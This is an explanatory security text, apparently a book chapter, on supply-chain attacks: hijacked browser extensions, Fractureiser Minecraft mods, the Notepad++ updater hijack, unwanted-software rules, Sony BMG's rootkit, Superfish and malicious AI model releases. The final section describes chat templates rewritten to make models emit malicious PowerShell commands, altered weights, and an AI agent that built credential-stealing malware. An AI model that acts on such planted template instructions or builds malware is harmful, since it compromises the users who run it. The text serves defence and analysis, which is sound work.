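In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that a group it calls ShadyPanda had turned browser extensions it already owned malicious. Three of them dated from 2018 or 2019, including Clean Master, which had more than 200,000 installations and Google's "Featured" and "Verified" badges. In mid-2024 an update turned Clean Master and four other extensions into backdoors. Every hour, the extensions checked a server for new code and ran it with full access to the browser. They also sent the group a record of every site the user visited. If someone opened the browser's developer tools, the extensions switched to harmless behaviour.

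These five extensions had about 300,000 installations. News reports such as Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) used a larger total that includes four million installations of five other Edge extensions from the same publisher. Koi describes two of those as comprehensive spyware but doesn't show that they were ever legitimate, so the smaller figure is the better one for extensions that turned malicious after years of normal operation.

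Koi believes the group planned to build trust first and attack later. The dates are consistent with that, but also with a publisher who ran honest extensions for years and then changed course, or who bought some of them along the way. Whichever is true, users could not infer from five years of good behaviour that the extensions would be safe in the sixth.

| Extension | How the attacker got control | Users | From malicious update to removal |
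|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender | Took over the project, apparently by buying it | About 2 million | About 4 months |
| Cyberhaven | Tricked an employee | Not published by the company | About 25 hours |
| Clean Master and four others | Already owned them | About 300,000 | More than a year |

Google reviewed and approved Cyberhaven's malicious update, so Koi, which sells software for monitoring extensions, goes too far when it says that stores review extensions when developers first submit them and don't monitor them afterwards. Google's review may not have been thorough enough. Reviewers would have less code to read if they compared each update with the previous version, and a new routine that downloads and runs outside code every hour ought to stand out.

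A case from August 2026 involved 18 malicious Chrome extensions and one for Edge (Zanki, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026), the criminals had built 14 of the 19 themselves and bought the other five from legitimate developers, so most of the extensions were not hijacked. All 19 worked as advertised until the criminals added malicious code over the previous six months. The 80,000 users in the headline are those of the most popular extension, which unlocks copying on web pages that block it. TechSpot doesn't say whether the criminals built or bought that one.

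### Fractureiser: mods that infected other mods

Minecraft players use *mods*, add-ons that change the game, and often install them in collections called modpacks. Mods for the Java version come as JAR files, which can contain any program code. In June 2023, players discovered malware in mods on CurseForge, a large download site, and in server plugins on the related Bukkit site. Investigators named it Fractureiser after one of the accounts that uploaded it.

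CurseForge's *Safeguarding our community* explains that the attacker created several accounts and uploaded infected files that looked like ordinary mods. A developer at Luna Pixel Studios, which makes popular modpacks, tried one. The malware then worked in stages:

1. The infected mod contacted a server, then downloaded and ran a small program.
2. That program installed a second one and set it to start with the computer.
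3. The second program downloaded the main malware, which stole browser cookies and passwords, along with Discord, Microsoft and Minecraft logins.
4. The main malware searched the computer for other JAR files and added the first stage to them.

The last step made the malware especially dangerous on developers' computers, because an honest developer could upload their own mod without knowing that the malware had altered it. The attacker also used the studio's account to publish infected files directly. It isn't certain how the attacker got in, but the *Modded Players Guide*, written by the volunteers who investigated the attack, mentions both password guessing and the malware itself. The affected accounts had two-factor authentication, which makes password guessing less likely, but a stolen cookie can let an attacker into an account that is already logged in.

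Checking the project page wouldn't always have revealed a malicious update. *Modded Minecraft Malware "fractureiser"*, the volunteers' running notes, describes modpack updates that the attacker archived immediately after uploading. Archiving hid the updates on the website, but programs that requested files directly from CurseForge could still find them.

At 0:40 UTC on 7 June, the volunteers learned of an unauthorised update to the modpack Better Minecraft. By 3:38 the hosting company had shut down the attacker's server, so newly downloaded mods could no longer fetch the rest of the malware. At about 7:00 the volunteers realised that the malware also infected other JAR files. One person had noticed the malware several days earlier but had kept quiet to collect more evidence without alerting the attacker. The delay produced a nearly complete set of samples but also gave the malware more time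 to spread.

CurseForge counted about 6,500 downloads of infected files. That count excludes copies shared elsewhere, and some downloaders may never have run the files. The company dates the attack to 7 June, but the volunteers found reports of infected files from mid-April. Bitdefender's *Infected Minecraft Mods Lead to Multi-Stage, Multi-Platform Infostealer Malware* also found that the attacker had compiled most of the related Windows samples between 20 April and 1 May.

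CurseForge scanned its whole collection, removed the infected files, released detection tools and added automatic tests for this and similar malware. It was considering digital signatures and stronger two-factor authentication but had not adopted them. Modrinth, a competing site, scanned ten months of uploads and found no infections, which the volunteers attributed entirely to luck. The fractureiser Mitigation Team (2023) met other members of the Minecraft community on 8 June to discuss prevention.

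Signing would help only if players' software required a signature from the right developer. Fractureiser removed signatures from the files it infected, and a program that accepts unsigned mods would have loaded them. Even this check could fail if the malware altered a mod on the developer's computer before the developer signed it.

### The hijacked Notepad++ updater

Notepad++ has its own updater, which gets the download address for the latest version from the project's server. On 2 February 2026, the developers disclosed that attackers had interfered with this process. The attackers had broken into the project's hosting provider in June 2025. Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates* reports that the attackers controlled a shared server until 2 September, then used stolen internal credentials to keep redirecting updates. They lost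 this access in December.

When a chosen victim's updater requested the latest version of Notepad++, the attackers sent back the address of a malicious installer, and the updater ran it. They did not change the editor's source code. Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks* reports that manual downloads from the official website were not affected. The developers and several researchers suspect a Chinese state-sponsored group, partly because the attackers selected their victims so carefully.

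Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identified attacks on about a dozen machines between July and October 2025. The machines belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam. Kaspersky can detect attacks only on computers that run its products, so there were probably more victims. The attackers changed their malware and servers about once a month.

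An ordinary hash check would have caught this attack, unlike the xz backdoor, because the installer differed from the one upstream released, but the older updater didn't check properly. From version 8.8.9, Notepad++ verifies the downloaded installer's signature and certificate and stops if either is wrong. Don Ho announced that version 8.9.2 also checks the server's reply that tells the updater what to download. An attacker who controls only the web server can no longer supply an arbitrary installer, though one who stole the signing key might.

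### Warnings about new owners and new permissions

A store could tell users when an extension changes hands. This might have helped users of The Great Suspender, since Oemcke announced the transfer only on GitHub, where few of them would have looked. But Cyberhaven's extension never changed owners, and Koi doesn't report a change of owner for Clean Master. In the 2026 campaign, such a notice could have covered at most the five extensions the criminals bought. A seller could also avoid the notice by handing over the developer account's password, leaving the store with no transfer to report.

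Permission prompts warn users about a malicious update only if it needs more access than the extension already has. The Great Suspender's buyer needed more and invented a reason to ask for it, but Cyberhaven's attacker could use the permissions customers had already granted. Koi points out that WeTab, the largest of ShadyPanda's Edge extensions, could already read every web address and cookie. An extension with that much access deserves a closer check from the start, because a later owner could misuse the access without triggering another prompt.

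### Pinning a version, or waiting

*Pinning* means staying on one approved version until someone deliberately approves another. If the examiner also records that version's hash, they can later confirm that a file is the exact one they checked. McConnell says that Chrome users could pin an extension only by installing it from its source code themselves, outside the store. After Fractureiser, the volunteers similarly advised players to use mods already known to be safe and avoid updating them.

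Pinning can also keep a bad version in place. The malicious version of The Great Suspender apparently switched off updates, which had the same effect, and most users missed the cleaned version. Pinning also doesn't control code that an extension downloads while it runs. Clean Master's file and its hash could stay the same while its operators sent it new instructions every hour. Manifest V3, Google's newer set of rules for extensions, bans running code from outside servers. McConnell expected this to make attacks like the one on The Great Suspender easier to find, but not to stop a buyer who puts malicious code in the extension itself. ShadyPanda's extensions got around one browser restriction on outside code by carrying their own interpreter, a program that runs other code.

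A less drastic policy is to install each update after a short delay. Waiting two days would have avoided Cyberhaven's malicious version, but waiting a week would have done nothing against Clean Master and little against The Great Suspender. Delays also work better when other people install the update immediately and report problems. If everyone waits a week, those reports start a week later too, although publishers and scanners can still find malware in the meantime.

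Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. Suppose a company uses 100 extensions, each with ten updates a year, and waits a week before installing each update. One of the 1,000 updates is malicious, and there is a 50% chance that someone exposes it within the week, so the delay prevents an average of 0.5 infections a year. Another 20 updates fix serious flaws. If each day without a fix carries a 0.1% chance of an attack, the delay causes 20 × 7 × 0.001 = 0.14 attacks a year, and waiting is safer. If the daily chance is 1%, the delay causes 1.4 attacks a year, and updating immediately is safer. The two risks are equal at a daily chance of about 0.36%, assuming that an attack does as much damage as an infection.

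Notepad++ users faced both risks at once. Someone who had switched off automatic updates in June 2025 would have avoided the malicious installers but kept the flawed updater. *CVE-2025-15556*, an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, links that flaw to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The safest way to get the fix was to download it manually from the official website and check its signature.

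Companies could let security fixes through at once and delay everything else, but someone would still have to compare each urgent update with the approved version, because an attacker can call any update a security fix. Jia Tan disguised repairs to the xz backdoor as ordinary bug fixes.

Publishers can also limit the damage. After the attack, Cyberhaven arranged to notify its security team of every new release, stopped employees from granting outside apps access without a review, and planned to release updates gradually. If only 5% of browsers received a new version on the first day, an attack found within 24 hours would reach no more than 5% of users. This works only if the account that publishes updates can't change the limit, since an attacker may control that account.

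## Judging what users were told: unwanted-software rules, Sony BMG and Superfish

The examiner's last check compares what a program does with what its publisher told users. It is useful even when the program isn't a copy of anything. Suppose an unknown company offers a free PDF converter that it wrote itself. The converter has no upstream version to compare it with, its name belongs to the company, and its signature may be valid. An examiner can still ask whether the company disclosed what the converter does and gave users a fair chance to refuse.

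Security companies publish rules for judging what users were told about a program. If a program breaks these rules but does too little harm to count as malware, the companies call it a *potentially unwanted program* (PUP) or *potentially unwanted application* (PUA).

### What the rules ask of publishers

Microsoft applies its rules to programs on Windows, while Google's *Unwanted Software Policy* covers software that people download from the web. AppEsteem, a private company, certifies consumer software and keeps a public list of "Deceptors", programs that break its most serious rules. AppEsteem's *ACR Compliance Skill for AI Coding Tools, and the complete ACR reference* contains 131 requirements, and breaking any of 57 of them can put a program on the list. The three sets of rules cover much the same ground:

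| | Microsoft | Google | AppEsteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before installation | Prominent notice of what the program does | Main functions described on screen in plain language | Disclosures visible without scrolling |
| Consent | Needed before installing software or sending user data | Users can skip any bundled program | Users accept or decline each offer separately |
| Control | Users can see when the program is active and stop it | No hidden behaviour or unexpected changes | The program normally stops when users close it |
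| Removal | Through the standard Windows uninstaller | Complete, with old settings restored | No programs left behind without consent |
| Honest claims | No exaggerated warnings about the device | No false claims about the system or the publisher | No words like "errors" in scan results |

The last row is aimed largely at "cleaner" programs. Microsoft says their free versions use alarming messages to frighten people into buying the paid version.

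The rules differ on whether clear disclosure is enough. Google and AppEsteem let an installer offer other companies' programs if it describes each one clearly and users can decline it. Microsoft classes software that makes such offers as a potentially unwanted application (PUA), even if the offers are clear. It also classes some kinds of software, such as cryptocurrency miners and torrent programs, as PUAs only when they run in organisations.

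Google puts the most weight on signatures and expects every program to have a valid one from a verifiable publisher. AppEsteem requires a signature for certification but doesn't label a program a Deceptor just for lacking one. Microsoft's criteria don't require a signature.

### Where malware begins

Microsoft defines malware as code that "compromises user security", for example by stealing personal information or letting an attacker control the device. It classes programs that take away the user's choice or control separately, as "unwanted software". It also has a third class, potentially unwanted applications (PUAs), which it says aren't malware. Google's policy lists the typical traits of unwanted software but doesn't define malware. One of AppEsteem's requirements bans malware, and most of the others cover deception, consent and control.

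Microsoft's classification of a program can depend on what the publisher tells users. A program that openly reports its users' browsing to a market research company is a potentially unwanted application (PUA). If it reports their browsing without notice and consent, it is unwanted software. If it also steals their passwords, it is malware.

A program's label affects how companies treat it. Microsoft's *Protect your PC from unwanted software* explains that Windows can warn users about a potentially unwanted application (PUA) and let them decide whether to install it. AppEsteem says security products block programs it labels Deceptors without asking the user. Google's *Unwanted software*, part of its advertising rules, says Google rejects ads for programs that hide what they do or change browser settings without the user's knowledge.

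### Why a clause in the licence isn't enough

Disclosing everything in the licence agreement isn't enough under Google's or AppEsteem's rules. Google's *Software Principles* says that important information should not be "buried in small print that requires you to scroll". AppEsteem requires a program that changes the browser's search engine to announce this on its download page and during installation, not only in the documents. AppEsteem's *Updated Deceptor requirements* (2017) made hard-to-find disclosures a reason for listing a program, after the company found publishers hiding them.

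AppEsteem is less strict about some technical changes. For instance, it accepts firewall changes if the publisher discloses them in the licence or another document. This is lenient, since a firewall change can weaken a computer's security and few users will read the disclosure.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. The study covered licences on websites, not ones that appear during installation, but people who want to finish installing a program probably don't read much more.

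The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had already acted on this problem in 2009. The retailer Sears had offered customers $10 to install software that would track their "online browsing". The software also collected information from shopping carts, online bank statements and prescription records. Sears fully disclosed this only in a long licence agreement. The FTC charged Sears with deception, even though the licence was accurate about the tracking. Under the settlement, Sears had to destroy the data and disclose any such tracking in future on a separate screen, before the licence.

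### Paid installation networks

Many unwanted programs used to arrive through *pay-per-install* networks, which were a large business in the mid-2010s. A software company paid a network for each new installation, and the network paid distributors of popular free programs to offer the company's software in their installers.

*Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, 2016) tracked four of the largest pay-per-install networks for a year and collected about 446,000 offers. In an average week, 59% of the offers were flagged by at least one antivirus product. The biggest buyers sold programs that inserted ads into web pages, changed browser settings or claimed to clean up the computer. These buyers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation.

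The researchers estimated from Google's download warning data that the networks caused more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Many of those attempts would have failed because Google was warning users about them. Many of the researchers worked for Google, which had a commercial interest because some of the programs replaced or covered its ads.

For *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (2016), Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero analysed 19 months of antivirus records from 3.9 million machines and found potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) on 54% of them. Other PUPs had carried out 65% of the PUP downloads, so installing one could lead to several more. They also found that PUPs and malware mostly spread through separate channels. This supported treating them as different problems, although some later cases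 don't fit the division so neatly.

### A PDF editor that waited 56 days

One such case is AppSuite PDF Editor, which people found through online ads while looking for PDF software or appliance manuals. Shetty, in *TamperedChef serves bad ads, with infostealers as the main course*, describes how the security company Sophos investigated it:

1. On 26 June 2025 the operators began promoting the editor through Google Ads and a group of PDF websites.
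2. The installer set up scheduled tasks and a startup entry so that the program would keep running after a restart.
3. For 56 days the editor stole nothing.
4. On 21 August the operators sent a command that activated a password stealer on the installed copies. It checked which security products the computer had, closed the browsers and took their saved passwords and cookies.

Sophos found more than 300 affected computers at over 100 customers. Shetty suggests the operators waited for their ads to finish, since paid campaigns typically run 30 to 60 days. An early theft might have exposed the program while the ads were still attracting victims.

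The delay also made it hard to catch the stealer by watching the program run. If an examiner had installed the editor on a random day during those 56 days and watched it for a week, the chance of the theft starting in that week would have been 7 in 56, or 12.5%, because only the last seven start days were close enough. The scheduled tasks were visible from the start, but many legitimate programs use them to check for updates. The operators had also signed the editor with certificates issued to companies in Malaysia and the United States.

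According to the security company Truesec, cited by Shetty, the same operators had used ads since August 2024 to promote OneStart and Epibrowser, both suspected PUAs. The two programs may have been a trial run for the later attack, in which case treating them as a mere nuisance gave the operators time to practise.

Researchers disagree about the malware's name. Kennedy (2026), in *Two Trojan Families Trotting in Through Google Search Ads*, says the real TamperedChef was a recipe app that received hidden commands, and that AppSuite PDF Editor contained a different malware family, BaoLoader. The editor's installation included the stealer, so careful analysis of the code could have found it before August, though the operators had heavily scrambled the code.

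### SilentMare: an updater with no known purpose

SilentMare, which Kennedy tracked from 2024 to the end of 2025, is harder to classify because nobody has seen it do its main job. It came with free tools such as PDF Skills, Zip This and ZapPDF, which its operators promoted through Google search ads. The tools offered real file conversions, and a separate updater worked in the background:

1. Usually once a day, a scheduled task started the updater, which sent the operators an identification number and the installation date.
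2. If the server replied with an access code, the updater downloaded an encrypted program.
3. The updater decrypted that program and ran it directly in memory, without saving it to disk.

Kennedy could not get the server to supply such a program, so its purpose remains unknown. Security products often class SilentMare as a PUA, but Kennedy considers this a mistake and calls it malware that prepares a computer for a later attack.

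An ordinary updater can also download and run new code, so this ability alone doesn't prove bad intent. SilentMare's uninstaller is better evidence of it. The uninstaller removed the desktop shortcut and the entry in Windows' list of programs and reported the uninstall to the operators, but it left both the tool and the updater on the computer. An honest publisher has little reason to keep a hidden updater for a program that the user thinks is gone.

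An examiner can reject SilentMare under the removal rules without determining what its operators intended. Google requires removal to be complete, and AppEsteem forbids leaving programs behind without consent. The tools also sent users' files to a server for conversion. A company whose employees converted contracts this way had given those contracts to an unknown third party, whether or not the updater received a payload.

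Kennedy classes a related family, HollowMare, as a PUA rather than malware. One version covered the screen with a window and, behind it, sent fake keystrokes to the browser to install an extension. Others changed the default search engine. Kennedy chose the PUA label because there was no sign of malicious intent beyond these actions. That is a narrow view of intent, since the only reason to cover the screen was to stop users from seeing what they hadn't agreed to. Under Microsoft's rules, a program that bypasses the browser's consent prompts is unwanted software. Kennedy still advises companies to treat both families as malware.

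### 319 extensions that rerouted searches

*Searchjacked* (Tuckner, October 2026) reported 319 Chrome extensions that intercepted users' searches. Many called themselves PDF converters, manual finders or safe search tools. Their operators had built them to intercept searches, unlike the extensions that criminals bought or hijacked.

An extension of this kind made the operator's server the browser's default search engine. The server recorded each query and sent the user to Yahoo or Bing, which showed ordinary search results and paid the operator for the referral. Arntz (2026) notes in *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* that the server often received a unique identifier with each query, which could let the operator link one person's searches over time, including those about health or money.

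The 13.4 million figure is an estimate of installations over about ten years, so it may count some people more than once. Europa Press's *Identifican 319 extensiones maliciosas de Chrome que manipulan las búsquedas* (2026) reports that 264 of the extensions, with 8.7 million users, were newly discovered. Tuckner had described the others in April 2025.

A permission check could easily have missed these extensions. Antipov (2026), in *319 расширений Chrome перехватывают ваши поисковые запросы*, describes Safe Game Search, which contained almost no code. It changed the search engine through a standard manifest setting and needed no additional permissions. Another, Predator Search, sent six identical queries to four different destinations, so its operator could evidently choose where each user ended up. Tuckner warned that this could lead people to phishing pages but found no evidence that it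 had.

Tuckner argues that an extension should count as malicious "by definition" if it only intercepts searches that people could have made anyway, hides from the store's search function and offers nothing else of value. These are good reasons to remove it, but calling it "malicious" groups it with password stealers, which require a different response. A company that finds a password stealer has to change every password. With one of these extensions, it mainly has to remove the extension and consider what its employees searched for.

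Under AppEsteem's rules, a browser extension that offers Yahoo or Bing searches may not send the queries through a third party unless its publisher runs a complete search service under its own brand. The extension must also do something more useful than open a search page. A publisher therefore can't comply just by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

Google's rules also require honest descriptions, but the operators advertised through Google Ads and distributed the extensions through Google's own store, some of them since 2016. Most of the extensions were unlisted, so people could install them through a direct link but couldn't find them by searching the store. This probably made researchers and suspicious users less likely to come across them.

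### Sony BMG: a famous publisher that hid its files

A well-known publisher can fail the disclosure test too. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG released 52 albums on CDs with a copy protection system called XCP, made by the British company First 4 Internet. When a customer put one of these discs into a Windows computer, a licence agreement appeared. If the customer accepted it, the disc installed a music player and software that interfered when other programs tried to copy the music.

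It also installed a *rootkit*, software that hides things from the rest of the system. Windows stopped showing any file, running program or system setting whose name began with "$sys$". The licence mentioned "a small proprietary software program" for protecting the music but didn't say the program would hide itself. The disc included no uninstaller, and deleting the files by hand could disable the CD drive.

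Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, discovered the rootkit while testing a program that looks for hidden files, and described it publicly on 31 October 2005. Because the rootkit hid anything whose name began with the right prefix, other people could use it too. Players of the online game World of Warcraft used it to hide cheating programs from the game's checks. On 10 November, security companies reported the first trojan that used the prefix to hide on affected computers.

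Sony BMG's first remedies made matters worse. Halderman and Felten (2006), in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, showed that its web-based uninstaller left behind a component that let any web page run code on the computer. They also found that MediaMax, another copy protection system on Sony BMG discs, copied files onto the computer before showing the licence and left them there even if the customer refused it.

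Antivirus companies responded slowly. The Finnish company F-Secure had told Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October but hadn't warned the public by the time Russinovich published his findings. Symantec's first removal tool made the files visible but left the copy protection in place. Microsoft announced on 12 November that it would remove the rootkit component. The security expert Bruce Schneier accused the antivirus companies of treating the software leniently because it came from a large corporation. They may also have worried about a law against bypassing copy protection, but that law didn't prevent them from telling customers about the hidden files.

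Sony BMG said it had shipped 4.7 million XCP discs and sold 2.1 million of them. It recalled the discs in November. Under a 2006 class-action settlement, customers could exchange an XCP disc for a clean one and receive either $7.50 and one free album download or three free album downloads. That December, the company agreed to pay $750,000 each to Texas and California, and $4.25 million to about 40 other states. A January 2007 settlement with the FTC required it to disclose such software clearly, get consent before installing it, provide a way to remove it, and pay up to $150 for damage to a customer's computer.

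The discs were genuine products from ordinary shops, so checks of their origin and name would have found nothing wrong. The copying restrictions weren't secret either. XCP would clearly fail today's rules because it hid its presence, prevented easy removal and gave users too little information to consent. It might also fail a requirement, introduced by AppEsteem in October 2026, that publishers protect their programs from misuse by others. Sony BMG presumably didn't intend to help trojan writers, but its software put customers at risk from them.

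### Superfish: one key for every laptop

In the second half of 2014, Lenovo sold hundreds of thousands of laptops with a preinstalled shopping program, VisualDiscovery, made by Superfish. When the user pointed at a product on a shopping site, the program showed ads for similar ones. To do this on encrypted sites, it had to read traffic that encryption is supposed to protect.

Browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm a website's identity, much as Windows does for software publishers. VisualDiscovery got around this by adding Superfish's own *root certificate* to the computer's list of trusted authorities:

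1. The user opened their bank's website.
2. VisualDiscovery intercepted the request and made its own encrypted connection to the bank.
3. It created a certificate in the bank's name and signed it with Superfish's private key.
4. The browser accepted the certificate because it trusted Superfish's root, and showed the usual padlock.

VisualDiscovery could then read everything that passed between the browser and the bank. Every laptop also contained the same private key, protected by a simple password. In February 2015 the security researcher Robert Graham extracted the key from the software and worked out the password, "komodia", within hours. Anyone with the key could set up a fake bank site on a café's wireless network, and an affected laptop would accept it as genuine. This risk remained after VisualDiscovery was uninstalled, because the root certificate stayed on the computer.

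Lenovo told users very little. According to the FTC's complaint, a pop-up appeared the first time someone visited a shopping site. It promoted the program's ability to find similar products but didn't mention that the program intercepted encrypted traffic. Closing the pop-up counted as agreeing. Users who noticed the small opt-out link could stop the ads, but the program kept intercepting their traffic.

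This time the response was faster. Microsoft updated its antivirus program to remove both VisualDiscovery and the certificate on 20 February, the day after Graham published the password. Lenovo had stopped preinstalling VisualDiscovery in January because of complaints, and later said it knew of no case of anyone exploiting the weakness. But an attack could easily have gone unnoticed, because the victim's browser would have shown no warning.

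In 2017 Lenovo settled with the FTC and 32 states, and paid the states $3.5 million. The FTC's order requires it to get users' express consent before preinstalled software injects ads or sends their browsing data to others. Lenovo also has to run a security programme for 20 years and let outsiders audit it.

AppEsteem now lists self-signed root certificates among the changes that need informed consent. Publishers have to explain what the certificate does, what could go wrong and how they reduce the risk, and offer simple buttons to accept or decline. But a well-designed consent screen wouldn't have made VisualDiscovery safe. A user can agree to a shopping assistant that reads encrypted pages, but can't reasonably be expected to discover that a stranger's laptop contains the same private key. An examiner therefore has to check for security flaws as well as disclosure.

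### Who decides what is unwanted?

Publishers of flagged programs often object that private companies have no right to decide what belongs on other people's computers. AppEsteem warns that once one security product detects a program, others tend to detect it too, and that getting those detections removed can take months.

Some of the criteria make this objection more convincing. Microsoft can flag a program because other security companies already do, so one company's mistake may be used as evidence by another. Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* lists "predominantly negative feedback or ratings from the user community" as a reason to flag a program, and a rival could fake such ratings. AppEsteem also has a financial interest. It gives its criteria and lists to antivirus companies for free, but its *Compliant Apps are Thriving Apps* advertises a paid service to the publishers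 it judges. It also offers free instructions for getting off the list.

American courts have considered the objection in two important cases. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed its advertising software. In 2006 it agreed to pay $3 million to settle FTC charges that it installed this software without proper notice. Kaspersky's antivirus program blocked the software, and Zango sued. In 2009 a federal appeals court sided with Kaspersky under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that provide tools for blocking material they or their users consider objectionable. The court pointed out that customers who disliked Kaspersky's choices could switch to another product. One judge agreed with the result but warned that a company might abuse this protection to block a competitor.

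In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging SpyHunter, a competing security program from Enigma Software, as a potentially unwanted program. Enigma accused Malwarebytes of doing this for anticompetitive reasons. In 2019 the same appeals court ruled that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival's program for such reasons. The court didn't decide whether Malwarebytes had that motive, but it allowed Enigma to try to prove it. In 2023 it added that calling a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim that the competitor may challenge as false, but it treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion.

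Security companies can reply that their customers pay them to make these judgements and can choose another product. Malwarebytes admits that it sometimes gets things wrong and lets publishers ask for reconsideration. Johnson of Microsoft said in 2013 that the company had narrowed its criteria because it didn't want to be "the Internet-police". The argument from customer choice is weaker when a product blocks a program without asking, since most users will never know that they had a choice.

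The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. People can reasonably disagree about whether a program makes a computer less pleasant to use, but anyone can uninstall one of the SilentMare tools and check whether its updater is still there.

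## Model releases: copied names, publisher accounts and signed weights

AI models spread much as open-source programs do. A developer trains and publishes a model, and other people download it, change it and publish the result. They mostly do this on *model hubs*, websites for sharing models. The dominant hub is Hugging Face, which NVIDIA has agreed to buy. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced the deal, put the hub's size at more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

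### What a release contains

The core of a model is its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has billions of them. A saved set of weights is a *checkpoint*, and someone who trains an existing checkpoint further produces a *fine-tune*. A release usually contains other parts as well, and an attacker can misuse most of them:

| Part | What it does | How an attacker can misuse it |
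|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | Change how the model behaves |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure to the program that loads it | Point that program to malicious code |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into pieces and turns them into numbers | Supply malicious code with it |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Add instructions that the user never sees |
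| Code | Loads or runs models that need something unusual | Include malware |
| Model card | Describes the model and explains how to use it | Make false claims or tell users to run a malicious file |

A weights file in Python's older pickle format can run code as soon as someone loads it, while the newer Safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them. People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, which packs the weights, configuration and chat template into one file.

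### Malware in the files, or a change in the weights

An attacker can put malicious code in the files that come with the weights, or change the weights so that the model behaves differently. Ordinary scanners can look for the code because it has to run on an ordinary computer. Altered weights are only different numbers, and an antivirus product can't detect that they make a model give bad answers.

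Scanners can miss a malicious script in a model repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, normally runs a model's own Python code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. In September 2026 an attacker began using this setting to infect servers through fake test versions of Qwen2, a family of Chinese models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 such repositories. The most popular contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's scanners, supplied by the outside companies Protect AI and JFrog, checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the script.

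JFrog's researchers caught a similar case on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that was built with an AI agent and stole passwords and keys from servers. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Anyone who read the Python files in these repositories could have found the malicious code.

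SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code even when trust_remote_code was off.

Chat templates are harder to classify, because a malicious template can make a model seem to misbehave when nobody has touched its weights. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two came from an account called Mir2k:

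1. The attacker added a Windows remote-control trojan to the end of each model file, after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files never read that part, so the models worked normally.
2. On 26 November the attacker rewrote the chat templates to make the models start every answer with a PowerShell command.
3. If a user ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

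The template is readable text, so it makes sense to check it before suspecting the weights. Düzgün's tool can remove the hidden program without changing the weights.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available under a different name on Ollama, another source of models. KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it, because its published hash matched that of the malicious file. A list of known bad hashes works well against an attacker who uploads the same file again.

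### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, under its Hugging Face account "openai". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version that the security company discovered on 7 May, under the account "Open-OSS". It worked like this:

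1. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat or loader.py.
2. The loader.py script displayed fake training output, so that it looked like a normal setup program. It then called a function whose name suggested that it was checking the files' hashes.
3. That function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window.
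4. The command downloaded another script, which asked for administrator rights and told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware. It then started the malware through a scheduled task named after the Edge browser's updater.
5. The malware stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots.

The attack worked only on Windows. On Macs and Linux computers, the hidden command failed without showing an error.

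The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated both figures. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of them came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The downloads averaged nearly four a second, which seems implausible for a new repository from an unknown account, but this rate doesn't show how many were real. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

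The malicious code was in the script, so the checks used for software applied unchanged. The account wasn't OpenAI's, the instructions differed from the original's, and anyone who read loader.py could see that it fetched and ran an outside command. An examiner could reject the release without examining the weights. Pinning a version would not have helped, because the script fetched its command from outside the release, as the Clean Master extension did.

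HiddenLayer also found six repositories from 24 April, under the account "anthfu", with a nearly identical loader. The loader fetched its command from the same address, and some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter followed anthfu. These matches suggest that the same people ran both accounts.

### When an account name becomes available again

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. Account names are unique, so nobody else can register "openai" while OpenAI has it. But *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, from Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42) showed that strangers could register the names of deleted accounts.

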